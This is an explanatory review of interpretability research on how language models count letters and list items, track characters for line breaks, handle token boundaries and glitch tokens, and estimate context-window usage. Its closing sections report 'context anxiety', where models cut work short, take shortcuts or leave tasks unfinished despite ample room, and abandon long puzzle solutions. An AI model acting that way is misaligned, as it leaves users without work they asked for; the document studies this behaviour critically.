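In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts with different answers, such as "The number of a's in apple is" and "The number of p's in apple is". The researcher then copies an activation from the first run into the second and checks whether the second answer moves towards the first. In ablation, the researcher switches a component off, or replaces its output with an average, and observes the effect on the answer.

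| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain enough information to work out the count | Whether the model uses it, and whether the probe reads the count or something that rises with it, such as prompt length |
| Logit lens | Which answer the activations favour at a given layer | Information in a form that the output matrix doesn't pick up |
| Activation patching | An activation affects the answer | What information the activation carries |
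| Ablation | The answer depends on a component | How the component normally works, because the later layers now receive activations unlike those in training |

### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* studied six models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. These models did about as well on letter counting as random guessing, many because they nearly always gave the same number. Prompts for the versions without post-training stopped just before the answer, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the next token had to be the count. The true count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so a model that always answered "1" would score 33 percent.

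The team trained a separate linear probe for each letter at each layer and tested it on words left out of the probe's training. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes at a word's individual tokens recovered the number of times a letter occurred in that token with more than 90 percent accuracy in the early layers. Probes at the word's last token recovered the total for the whole word with more than 80 percent accuracy, so the network had apparently combined letters from several tokens. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy stayed below 80 percent. The probes could often recover the right count even when the model went on to give a wrong one.

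The probe results may overstate how well the models count. The team didn't use control tasks because a probe can't have memorised words it has never seen, but it could still use a word's length as a clue. The task was also easier for some letters. The team included a count only if at least 1,000 words had that count, so a probe for q probably only had to tell zero from one.

To find where the right answer gets lost, the team used the logit lens on about 100 prompts that each model had answered wrongly. At each layer they computed the gap

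Δp = P(answer the model gave) − P(correct answer).

The gap grew mainly in the last two layers. The table gives each component's average contribution, in percentage points of probability.

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward step, second-to-last layer | 4 | negligible |
| Attention step, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward step, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

The team concluded that these components suppress the correct answer. But they included only prompts the model got wrong, and a model's answer is its most probable token, so the gap had to end up positive. Only the gap's late growth is informative, and a gap can grow without any suppression. For example, if the last layer raises "1" from 30 to 50 percent while the correct "2" stays at 20 percent, the gap grows from 10 to 30 points.

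Activation patching gave weaker results. The team measured how far the correct answer's score led the other likely answers, and calculated what share of the lost lead each copied activation restored:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the lead is 2 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, and copying one activation raises it from −1 to −0.7, the share restored is 0.3/3, or 10 percent. No attention layer consistently restored much. The effects were mostly below 5 percent and scattered over many layers, so the team found no dedicated route for letter information to reach the answer.

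One attention head in Qwen2.5-3B worsened results by 10 to 15 percent, which the team takes as further evidence of suppression in the final layer. But they place the head in layer 32, and Venkatesh reports that the model has 36 layers, so either the layer number or the description of it as final must be wrong.

The team did not test whether the models counted correctly with the late components switched off. Larger models and post-trained versions showed the same pattern, although most models alternated between "1" and "2" after post-training. The study provides good evidence that a probe can recover letter counts that don't reach the answer, but weaker evidence that the last layers actively override them.

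### Ten apples in a row

Venkatesh did test what happens without the suspect component, on a task that doesn't involve letters. The prompt lists the word "apple", a single token, ten times and asks how often it appears. The five post-trained models have 1 to 7 billion parameters.

Venkatesh trained probes at each layer to predict the number of apples. Each probe's score is its R², the share of the variation in the true count that its predictions account for, where 1 is perfect. For models that answered incorrectly, the table gives the score at the layer where the model settled on the wrong answer, and for the others, the score at the last layer.

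| Model | Answer for ten apples | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 0.84 |

The probes scored highest on models that couldn't answer the question. Part of the difference comes from the choice of layer, since the two models that answered correctly reached 0.995 and 0.985 at earlier layers. Even so, a high probe score doesn't predict a right answer.

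It may not show that the model has counted apples, either. The probes had only 13 prompts per model to learn from, with 3 to 15 apples, and each extra apple made the prompt one token longer. A probe that read nothing but the position of the last token would have scored just as well. Varying the length of the instruction would separate the two explanations. Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour gives some reason for suspicion. When one of the ten words was "banana", it still answered 10, as if it were estimating the length of the list. (It did answer 0 when all ten words were "banana".)

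Venkatesh used the logit lens to trace each wrong answer to the feed-forward step of a layer 85 to 93 percent of the way through the network, and described that step as overwriting a correct count. That description fits Llama-3.2-3B with ten apples, where the favoured answer was "10" before the step and "14" after it. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, the favoured answer before the step was "12" for every list of 8 to 15 apples, and the step replaced it with another fixed answer.

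Ablation also worked better on the larger model. Venkatesh set the step's output to zero in both models, and in Llama-3.2-3B also tried replacing that output with its average over lists of ten different words.

| True count | Llama-3.2-1B, intact | Llama-3.2-1B, set to zero | Llama-3.2-3B, set to zero | Llama-3.2-3B, set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
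| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

The smaller model gave one right answer when intact and none after ablation. The larger model answered 14 for ten, eleven and twelve apples when intact, and 11, 11 and 13 when the component's output was replaced with its average. The larger model's results are the best evidence in either study that a late component pulls a model away from a roughly correct count.

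Small changes in format also removed the error. Llama-3.2-3B counted correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, and when Venkatesh rephrased the request as a "how many" question. Llama-3.2-1B answered 10 for a list of ten 1s or ten 0s, but 8 for ten copies of "cat", "the" or "X". The wrong number seems to be a learned response to a run of repeated words.

### Whether anything hides the count

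Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, proposes that nothing needs to suppress the count, because the output matrix was never reading it. Each token's score is the product of the final activations h and that token's row w in the output matrix. Suppose the activations change by a fixed amount c each time the count n goes up by one:

h = h₀ + n·c, so w·h = w·h₀ + n·(w·c).

If w and c are at right angles, w·c is zero, and the score for "3" is the same whether the true count is 3 or 7. Garcia measured the cosine of the angle between them in Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-410M. The cosine is 0 at a right angle and 1 for parallel directions, and it never exceeded 0.032. Two random directions in a space this large have an average cosine of about 0.012, so chance would produce near-right angles. The cosine was about 0.1 for information that the models do express.

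Garcia then retrained only the nine rows of Qwen3-8B's output matrix that belong to the digits 1 to 9. With the answer restricted to those digits, letter counting went from 49.3 to 98.0 percent correct, and counting animals in a short passage went from 13.7 to 60.7 percent. When the model could choose any token, it got none of the animal counts right, because other tokens outscored the digits.

I would read the first result cautiously. Nine rows of the output matrix trained to turn final activations into digits are a linear probe, so their success confirms that the information is there but gives little evidence about whether the original model had an answer it couldn't express. Training small additions to the attention weights worked much better, reaching 83.1 percent correct in free generation on a mix of counting and addition. Attention controls what information reaches the final position,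 so the problem probably starts before the output matrix, as Garcia also concludes.

Ait Hou and colleagues probed larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 3 to 15 items. When a model miscounted a list, a probe on its last layer still gave the right number 85 to 96 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for a probe trained on shuffled counts. But a probe trained only on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every longer list and never got one right. If the activations held the count as a steadily growing quantity, the probe should have been able to continue past 10.

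They also tried to undo the errors by multiplying the output of one late feed-forward step by −0.5. In Qwen2.5-32B this corrected 84 answers and spoiled 182. On held-out errors with odd-length lists, it fixed 20 percent for that model and 25 percent for Qwen2.5-14B, but only 5.5 percent for Gemma-2-27B, which also mistakenly replaces odd counts with nearby even ones. If a single component were masking a finished count, reversing its output should have corrected more answers than it spoiled.

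Some of the habit exists before post-training. On lists of common words, the base version of Qwen2.5-32B was 47 percentage points less accurate for 11, 13 and 15 items than for 10, 12 and 14. After post-training, the difference was 77 points.

So when a model miscounts, an outsider can often work out the right count from its activations. For most models, there is little evidence that a finished answer was present and something blocked it. Most of the models are also small, and newer ones have replaced nearly all of them. In Venkatesh's test, the apple error was already gone in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, but the list errors persisted in much larger ones.

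### Counting characters to the end of a line

Language models do better at a kind of counting that comes up in ordinary text. Lines in source code, old emails and court rulings often break at a fixed width. To predict the line break, a model needs the number of characters so far in the line, the width of the earlier lines and the length of the next word, but its input contains none of these numbers. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older and smaller models, predicts these breaks.

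One of their prompts has lines of at most 50 characters and ends with the unfinished line "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would add nine more, including the space before it, so the model predicts a line break. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. The team also wrapped ordinary prose at 28 widths between 15 and 150 characters, and Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

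The count starts from the token embeddings, which carry information about how many characters each token has. Attention heads in the first layer then estimate the number of characters since the last line break, roughly by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four and correcting for longer or shorter tokens. For a line of ten tokens, the estimate before correction would be about 40 characters. Each head covers part of the range, and the second layer refines the sum.

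The result is a running total, which the model stores as a position on a curve rather than as a single growing number. The average activations for the counts from 1 to 150 lie along this curve, which winds through six dimensions somewhat like a coiled spring. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either a very large range of values or very little space between neighbours. The winding keeps neighbouring counts apart without very large values.

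The curve also makes comparison easy. As a simplified picture, imagine each count i as a clock hand at the angle iθ, and each line width k as a hand at kθ. Attention multiplies a query by a key, and for two hands of length 1 the product is cos((k − i)θ), which is largest when they point the same way. If an attention head first turns the count's hand forward by εθ, the product becomes

cos((k − i − ε)θ),

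which is largest when k − i = ε. With ε = 5, the head responds most strongly five characters before the end of the line, whatever the line's width. Multiplying two plain numbers wouldn't work, because the product of i and k just keeps growing and has no peak where they match.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do this kind of turning, each with a different offset. A single head gives similar output with 5 and with 17 characters left, but the combined output of several heads differs between the two cases. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A simple classifier based on this boundary ranks a place that needs a line break above one that doesn't 91 percent of the time.

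The team tested the account by changing the model's activations. Removing the six dimensions that hold the character count made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. When the team replaced activations in the aluminum prompt with the average activations for a different count, this changed whether the model predicted a break. So Haiku uses this count when it predicts a line break.

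They also used the account to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads normally attend to the previous line break, but in listings of code changes they also attend to the marker "@@". Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew their attention away and disrupted the model's prediction, without changing the line's length. The team tried 180 two-character sequences, and only a few, mostly from code, had a large effect. The same insertion changed Haiku's answers when they asked it which of two pieces of text was shorter, so the length estimate affects at least some explicit judgements.

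Probes for the exact count were typically off by about five characters. An error that large would ruin a letter count, where the answer is usually between 1 and 3. The experiments show that a model can learn the lengths of its tokens and keep a running total because both help it predict text, but they don't show whether Haiku could state how many characters a line has.

Probing alone would have missed most of these findings. The team first tried probes and patching but made little progress because they were looking for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width.

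Outsiders can't check the work on Haiku because its weights are private, but they can look for the same mechanism in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* used the same line-wrapping test and found components that track the position in the line there too. Larger models weren't always better at placing the breaks. An earlier analysis, cited by Gurnee and colleagues, identified placing line breaks as one of the main skills of a very small Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

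## Whether models know where their tokens begin and end

A model that receives "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry" could know every letter in the word and still be unable to say that it is split after the first r and after the w. Knowing the letters helps the model predict typos, rhymes and spelling lessons, but hardly any text except documents about tokenizers depends on where words are split.

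Token boundaries are present in a language model's input because each token has its own position. But each token arrives as an embedding, so to report the boundaries, the model would have to turn each embedding into letters and mark where one token's letters end and the next token's begin.

### One string, one cut

A byte-pair tokenizer always splits the same string in the same way. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls this split the canonical encoding. Hundreds of other token sequences also spell "Hello, world", but they never occur in the training data. A model can therefore treat the tokens and the string as the same thing without doing any worse in training.

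A word's usual split into tokens also isn't easy to guess from its spelling. GPT-2's vocabulary includes both "Th" and "ing", yet its tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" and "hing".

Training rewards a model for learning which token sequences never occur, since any probability it gives them is wasted. Vieira and colleagues write Z for the probability that a token sequence sampled from the model is canonical, meaning one the tokenizer would produce. A model that had learned perfectly which sequences are canonical would have Z = 1. If Z is below 1, discarding the non-canonical sequences and rescaling the probabilities of the rest brings the model closer to the true distribution by −log₂ Z bits, which is 0.15 bits at Z = 0.9 and 1 bit at Z = 0.5. Corrections of this kind made held-out text more probable for several models, so those models had not fully learned which sequences are canonical.

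### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model receives one of these impossible sequences. They ran three post-trained models on 20 benchmarks, including maths problems, trivia and science questions, and changed only how the prompts were cut into tokens. One version split the usual tokens further at random, and the other split the text into single characters. The table gives the average share of normal performance each model kept across the benchmarks.

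| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B, for example, solved 87.3 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, with the usual tokens and 81.2 percent with random splits, so it kept 93 percent of its performance. This measure overstates how well models do on multiple-choice tests because it doesn't correct for guessing. With single characters, OLMo-2-7B fell from 93.8 to 60.2 percent on COPA, where each question has two options. That counts as keeping 64 percent of its performance, although guessing would score 50 percent on the test. Qwen's small losses are much better evidence that a model can understand text in pieces it has never seen together.

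Splitting text into tokens in unusual ways sometimes helped. Llama-3.1-8B counted letters correctly 73.5 percent of the time with single-character tokens and 66.5 percent with its usual tokens. On sums with ten-digit numbers, its accuracy rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent when the digits were grouped from the right. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Grouping from the right gives 8, 492, 079 and 913, which match the billions, millions, thousands and units.

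Models without post-training couldn't reply sensibly to prompts split into single characters. Asked for a recipe, one said it was "glade tio hear" from the user, then began repeating itself. Models replied fluently after the first stage of post-training, but this depended on the template that separates the user's message from the answer. When Zheng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model without the template, the share of its output that matched a list of common English words fell from 78.6 to 7 percent.

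Two further tests on Llama-3.1-8B suggest why. In the first, the model had to repeat a word that was split into unusual tokens, correcting any typos. It succeeded 90.8 percent of the time before post-training and 92.0 percent after. In the second, it had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was spelled correctly but split in an unusual way. It scored 48.2 percent before post-training and 55.8 percent after, where guessing would give 50. The model recognised the words but couldn't reliably tell an unusual split from a typo.

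That confusion makes sense given the training data. The tokenizer always splits a correctly spelled word the same way, so unusual pieces in that data always came from a different string, often a typo such as "dicionary". The models therefore treat different token sequences as the same word, but not quite as the same string.

Ordinary prompts also contain words that are split into several tokens. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally did better on a variety of tasks when no word in the input was split. Split words also tend to be rarer, which may account for some of the difference.

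### How the pieces become a word

A model has to combine the pieces of a word before it can use the word's meaning. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) split single-token words such as "cats" into pieces such as "ca" and "ts", then searched the model's activations for the original word. The results indicated that models put such words back together.

Llama-2-7B handles some split words much better than others. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) compared the model's activations near the end of the network for a split word with those for the same word as one token. The cosine similarity was 0.94 for "folder" but only 0.51 for "food", though both splits began with "fo". When the similarity was in the top fifth, the model's most probable next token was the same as for the intact word 78 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in the bottom fifth.

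The effect of splitting a word can depend on where it is split. When "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it did for the whole word. When it was split into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

Llama-2-7B starts combining the pieces of a split word in its first few layers. Attention in the second layer carries a small signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last piece's embedding. Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models, some of which took up to ten layers to finish. They also cite earlier work in which the last position of a multi-token word lost information about the preceding tokens within the early layers. If later layers work mainly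 with the assembled word, a model may have little information left at that position for reporting where the word was split.

### Tokens that training left out

Reassembly relies on pieces that appeared often in the model's training data. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described tokens that models had almost never seen in training. While grouping the embeddings of GPT models by similarity, Rumbelow and Watkins repeatedly found strange tokens near the centre of the whole set of embeddings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these two, it wrote "distribute" for the first and "182" for the second. A GPT-3 model spelled "SpaceEngineers" as S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D and responded to other tokens with evasions or insults.

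Rumbelow and Watkins then tested every one of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary with a request to repeat it. After two rounds, 374 still caused trouble. About 133 of these produced truly strange behaviour. The other 241 were often fragments that rarely appear alone, and ChatGPT completed them, turning "bsite" into "website" and "ignty" into "sovereignty".

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the tokenizer came from a broader body of text than the one used to train the network. Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of the post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, traced several of the names to r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count upwards one comment at a time. Some members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of comments, which could have made their usernames frequent enough to become tokens. If developers later filtered out comments that were only numbers, the network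 would hardly ever have received those tokens.

The embedding table still has a row for each such token, but training has done little or nothing to make the row meaningful. GPT-2 uses one table for both input and output, so training does change these rows, but mainly by lowering the token's score as an output. When a user types the name, the network receives a list of numbers that is close to arbitrary. The problem is the token, since the model might read the same string without trouble in smaller pieces.

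GPT-4 had the problem too. Willison collected examples from 2023 in which it read the token " davidjl", which probably came from the username of another r/counting member, as "jndl" or "jspb". The prompt engineer Riley Goodside called such tokens "glitch tokens".

*Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) automated the search for tokens that training had barely used. Its method analyzes the tokenizer, examines the model's weights and tests the model with prompts. Unused tokens tend to have similar rows in the embedding matrix, so a program can rank the whole vocabulary and then ask the model to repeat only the likely candidates.

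Recent models probably still have some glitch tokens, though the famous ones no longer cause much trouble. ChatGPT appeared to be fixed by 14 February 2023, and a later reviewer on LessWrong wrote that the behaviour was mostly or entirely gone from newer versions. But *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) lists 9,819 candidate glitch tokens in GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. They make up 4.88 percent of its vocabulary and include Chinese gambling and lottery spam.

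That count is an upper estimate of the number of glitch tokens, because the method never runs the model. It flags any token that scores more than two standard deviations below the average on a statistic computed from the weights. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 2.3 percent of any vocabulary would be flagged. The lowest scores in GPT-OSS-120B belonged to reserved entries that stand for no text, and the lowest in Gemma-2-2B belonged mostly to single characters and control characters, which looked more like duplicate entries than glitch tokens.

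*GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes to repair glitch tokens in a trained model by retokenizing the text around them. This approach fits the finding that models can read familiar pieces in new combinations.

### Prompts that stop inside a token

A tokenizer can also split text in an unusual place when a prompt ends in the middle of a word. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Llama-3.2-1B, whose vocabulary has a single token for " processing". When a prompt ends with " natural language processin", the tokenizer splits the last word into " process" and "in". The obvious next letter is "g", but the model gives it a probability of 0.002.

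The full phrase has a probability of 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ in its usual tokens. When the prompt's ending forces the other split of the same text, the probability is 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵, about 30 million times lower.

The model's estimate is low because "processing" was always a single token in its training data, so g never came after the tokens " process" and "in". The model learned this pattern, even though a person would see an unfinished word.

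English prompts usually don't end in the middle of a token. Tokens can begin with a space but don't normally end with one after a word, so a prompt that ends with a complete word and no trailing space also ends at a token boundary. Chat services avoid the problem by separating the prompt from the reply with special tokens. But Chinese has no spaces between words, and 14 to 25 percent of its word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In code, most tokenizers join punctuation marks, such as the brackets and colon in "main():", into one token.

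Xu and colleagues measured the effect by asking models to repeat a text and supplying the beginning of the repetition. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B continued correctly when that beginning stopped inside a token, when they moved its end back to a token boundary, and when they applied two remedies to the original prompt.

| Text | Stops inside a token | Stops at a boundary | Token healing | ByteSampler |
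|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| German | 16% | 89% | 83% | 100% |
| Code | 5% | 88% | 94% | 100% |

Token healing removes the prompt's last token and lets the model choose a new one that starts with the removed text. Going back one token isn't always enough. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives an example where token healing produces "Hello, worlwide". ByteSampler, from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), considers every valid token sequence that could cover the prompt. On average, it needed about one extra run of the network or less.

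Larger models did no better, and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how their tokenizer splits text, and so rule out "g" more strongly. If so, the error comes from knowing the tokenizer well, in the limited sense that the knowledge shapes predictions. DeepSeek-V3's developers tried to reduce the problem by randomly splitting some punctuation tokens during training, but published no experiment that isolates the effect.

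### Asking a model to show its splits

A model's predictions can depend on token boundaries even if the model can't say where they are. The direct test would be to ask a model to mark each boundary in a word and compare its answer with the real tokenizer's output. A search found no published test of this kind, though one may exist. The closest is the misspelling test by Zheng and colleagues, where Llama-3.1-8B did little or no better than guessing. The model couldn't reliably recognise an unusual split into tokens, but it didn't have to say where any token began.

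Such a test would need carefully chosen words. A model could get "unhappiness" right by splitting it into meaningful parts, or "strawberry" by recalling a web page about the famous question. "Thing" is a better test of GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits the word after the T, where few people would. Long words such as "antidisestablishmentarianism" also help, because different tokenizers split them differently, as Roberts and colleagues found. A model that knew its own token boundaries should match its own tokenizer more often than it matches others, and more often than a different model does when asked to guess the same boundaries. Counting the tokens in a whole passage would be a looser test, because a model could estimate the total from the length of the text without locating any boundaries.

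## Estimating how much of the context window is used

A model working through a long document or a coding task can run out of context window. To report how much room is left, it must subtract the number of tokens already in the window from the window's size. It knows the size only if it has been told. It could in principle get the token count from the position signals described earlier, or from the length of the text.

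An error in either the window size or the amount used carries over to the estimate of what remains, and it matters more as the window fills. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens and a model always underestimates the tokens it has used by 10 percent. After 100,000 tokens, it would report 110,000 left instead of 100,000. After 190,000, it would report 29,000 left instead of 10,000.

A wrong window size can do more damage. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists a window of 200,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1 million for Sonnet 4.6. If Sonnet 4.6 repeated the older figure from its training data after using 150,000 tokens, it would report 50,000 tokens left instead of 850,000.

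Besides the visible conversation, the count also includes the system prompt, tool descriptions, images, documents and the model's own reasoning. The total can fall, because for some older models the service removes the reasoning from the history before the next turn, and chat applications may drop the oldest messages.

A model gets no signal when it reaches the context limit, because Anthropic's service rejects the input or stops the output. An outside program can get the exact count, since the service reports token usage with every response. The model has no privileged access to this number, so its estimate can at best match the count its operator already has.

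### The four-characters rule

People without a tokenizer often estimate a token count by dividing the number of characters by four. *Understanding Claude Code's Context Window* (2025), a blog post, gives 3 to 4 characters, or about 0.75 words, per token of English. "The dog eats the apples" has 23 characters, so dividing by four gives 5.75 tokens, close to the five that GPT-2's tokenizer produces.

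It works much worse on some other kinds of text. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) asked models to write out solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in lines such as "Move disk 1 from Peg A to Peg C". They give a length of about 13 tokens per line for most of their models and about 25 for Claude, whose tokenizer splits the line differently.

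| Text | Characters | Estimate (characters ÷ 4) | Token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog eats the apples" | 23 | 5.75 | 5 (GPT-2) |
| One move, with its line break | 32 | 8 | about 13; about 25 for Claude |
| All 4,095 moves for 12 disks | about 131,000 | about 32,800 | about 53,200; about 102,400 for Claude |

By the rule, the full solution would fill 16 percent of a 200,000-token window. By the count for Claude, it would fill 51 percent.

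Counting words works better here. Each line has nine words, which gives 12 tokens at 0.75 words per token. But the word rule fails on a name in code such as "authentication_middleware", which it counts as one word but which is 5 to 7 tokens according to the blog post. Dividing its 25 characters by four gives 6.25. Both rules are averages, and neither allows for differences between tokenizers.

### Asking models for the count

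A model that edits its own context needs to detect when the window is filling up. *Context Language Models*, the study that found recurring guesses such as 6.2K and 9.8K, is about models that treat their context as a file they can shorten or rewrite as they work. To test whether existing models could detect when to do this, the team gave three of them the same 50 inputs of varying length, asked for the number of tokens in the current context, and compared the answers with the provider's counts.

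GPT-5.4 gave the most accurate estimates, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. The estimates got worse as the prompts got longer, and the models kept giving the same few numbers for the longer ones, including 10.4K. A model that read its position accurately would give different figures for prompts of different lengths.

The team then placed a true token count a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the input. This improved the estimates, and a count closer to the end helped more.

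Such a hint should help even if the model is no better at judging length, because it leaves less text to judge. Suppose a model guesses 30 percent too low on any stretch of text. On a 20,000-token prompt with no hint, it will be off by 6,000 tokens. If it reads at the halfway point that it has used 10,000, it only has to estimate the rest and will be off by 3,000. With the hint at three-quarters, it will be off by 1,500. So I take the improvement as evidence that models can use a number they are given, but not as strong evidence that they can sense their position.

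The team adopted hints as a temporary measure and suggested that future training could include such signals. Models also need the separate skill of acting on the count. In tests with a limit of 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-27B edited its context 2.6 times per task on a set of coding tasks. Qwen3.5-9B edited its context 1.4 times per task and made no edits in half of the tasks. Its context typically peaked at 30,200 tokens, close to the limit, compared with 17,600 for Qwen3.6-27B.

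### Telling the model what is left

Anthropic's service tells some Claude models how much of the context window they have used. It puts the size of the window in the system prompt and adds a line with the number of tokens used and remaining each time the model uses a tool, such as a program that searches files. In the documentation's example, the model has used 35,000 of 200,000 tokens and has 165,000 left. Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 receive these lines.

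Anthropic calls this feature "context awareness". A model that uses it reads a number from its prompt, as any reader of the prompt could, and still has to estimate its usage between updates. If it writes 10,000 tokens before its next tool call, the last figure it received is 10,000 tokens out of date.

Many newer models, including Sonnet 5.5 and every Opus model since 4.7, don't receive the automatic lines. Developers can instead set a task budget, a number of tokens for the model to use on one task, and the service inserts a running countdown. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of a model that checks a software project for security problems with a budget of 100,000 tokens.

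| Step | Tokens counted | Budget left |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons and requests a first check | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| It reads the result (2,800), reasons and requests a second check (4,000) | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| It reads the result (1,200) and writes its report (6,000) | 7,200 | 81,000 |

The developer's software resends the whole conversation at each step, but the task budget counts each piece of text only once. If the service replaces earlier text with a summary during the task, the context window has more room, but the tokens already used still count against the budget. The model can overrun the budget because nothing enforces it, though a separate limit on the length of each response does cut the model off.

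### Context anxiety

Some models cut their work short as if the context window were nearly full when it isn't. Developers call this behaviour context anxiety, though nobody has shown that it involves an emotion. The name comes from *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), a blog post by Cognition about its own coding agent, Devin. The post gives no figures on how often the behaviour occurred.

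Cognition described Sonnet 4.5 as the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. Near the limit, the model summarized its progress and hurried to finish. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even when it had plenty of room left. Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop this, so the company repeated them at the end.

Switching on a test version of the model with a 1-million-token window, but never letting it use more than 200,000 tokens, worked well. Anthropic's documentation suggests why. The total in the system prompt matches the window available to the request, so if Devin's requests included that line, it would have read 1 million. After 150,000 tokens, the model would have been told that 850,000 remained instead of 50,000. On this reading, the behaviour changed because the model's "awareness" was mostly a response to a stated number.

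Cognition also found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and that its wrong estimates were very precise. An out-of-date usage line can't be the reason, since it would make the remainder look too large. Sonnet 4.6's low guesses in the 50-input test would also make it look too large. The two reports cover different models in different settings, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that Claude models don't always err in the same direction.

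Anthropic found the same behavior in Sonnet 4.5 when building software to run coding agents for hours. Summarizing the earlier conversation didn't stop it, so the engineers had to clear the context and start a fresh agent with notes from the last one. Opus 4.5 mostly lacked the behavior, so they dropped the restarts.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that in very long sessions this 2026 model still occasionally suggests a new session or trims its own work, most often when the surrounding software shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. The guide advises developers to hide the count where they can, and otherwise to tell the model that it has ample room. If the software summarizes old text automatically, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests telling the model about this and instructing it not to stop early.

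Whether the advice to hide the count applies depends on what the developer wants. Task budgets show the same model a countdown, for developers who want it to wrap up as the tokens run out.

### Testing it on a puzzle

Igbinedion and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure context anxiety. They chose the Tower of Hanoi because the length of the answer is known in advance. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 4,095 for twelve. They gave six models 30 puzzles at each of nine sizes and analysed 1,585 answers.

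Language models acting as judges then searched the reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. This is a worry about the length of the output, so it only partly overlaps with Cognition's observation. Compared with the consensus of three people on 50 traces, the judges flagged 21 percent of the traces that the people had passed and missed 20 percent of those that the people had flagged.

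After each answer, the team showed the model its solution and asked how many tokens it contained. Models that had expressed the worry overestimated by 24 percent on average, and the others underestimated by 19 percent. The team attributes giving up to overestimating the length of the answer, but this is uncertain because the models made these estimates only after answering.

To measure the effect on performance, the team fitted the equation

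accuracy = α + β·C + (a constant for the model) + (a constant for the number of disks) + error,

where C records whether the worry appeared. The two constants allow for some models being better and some puzzles harder, so β compares like with like. It came out at −0.153, or about 15 percentage points lower accuracy. Correct answers that included the worry were also about 2,300 tokens longer, or 54 percent. Neither result settles which way the influence runs. A model that is already losing track of a puzzle may be more likely both to fail and to comment on its length.

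The models differed greatly in how often their failures involved giving up. The table shows these rates alongside the models' output limits and the length of the 12-disk solution in tokens, calculated from the team's figures of 13 and 25 tokens per move.

| Model | Failures that involved the worry | Output limit | Tokens in the 12-disk solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 64,000 | about 102,400 |
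| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60,000 | about 53,200 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 60,000 | about 53,200 |
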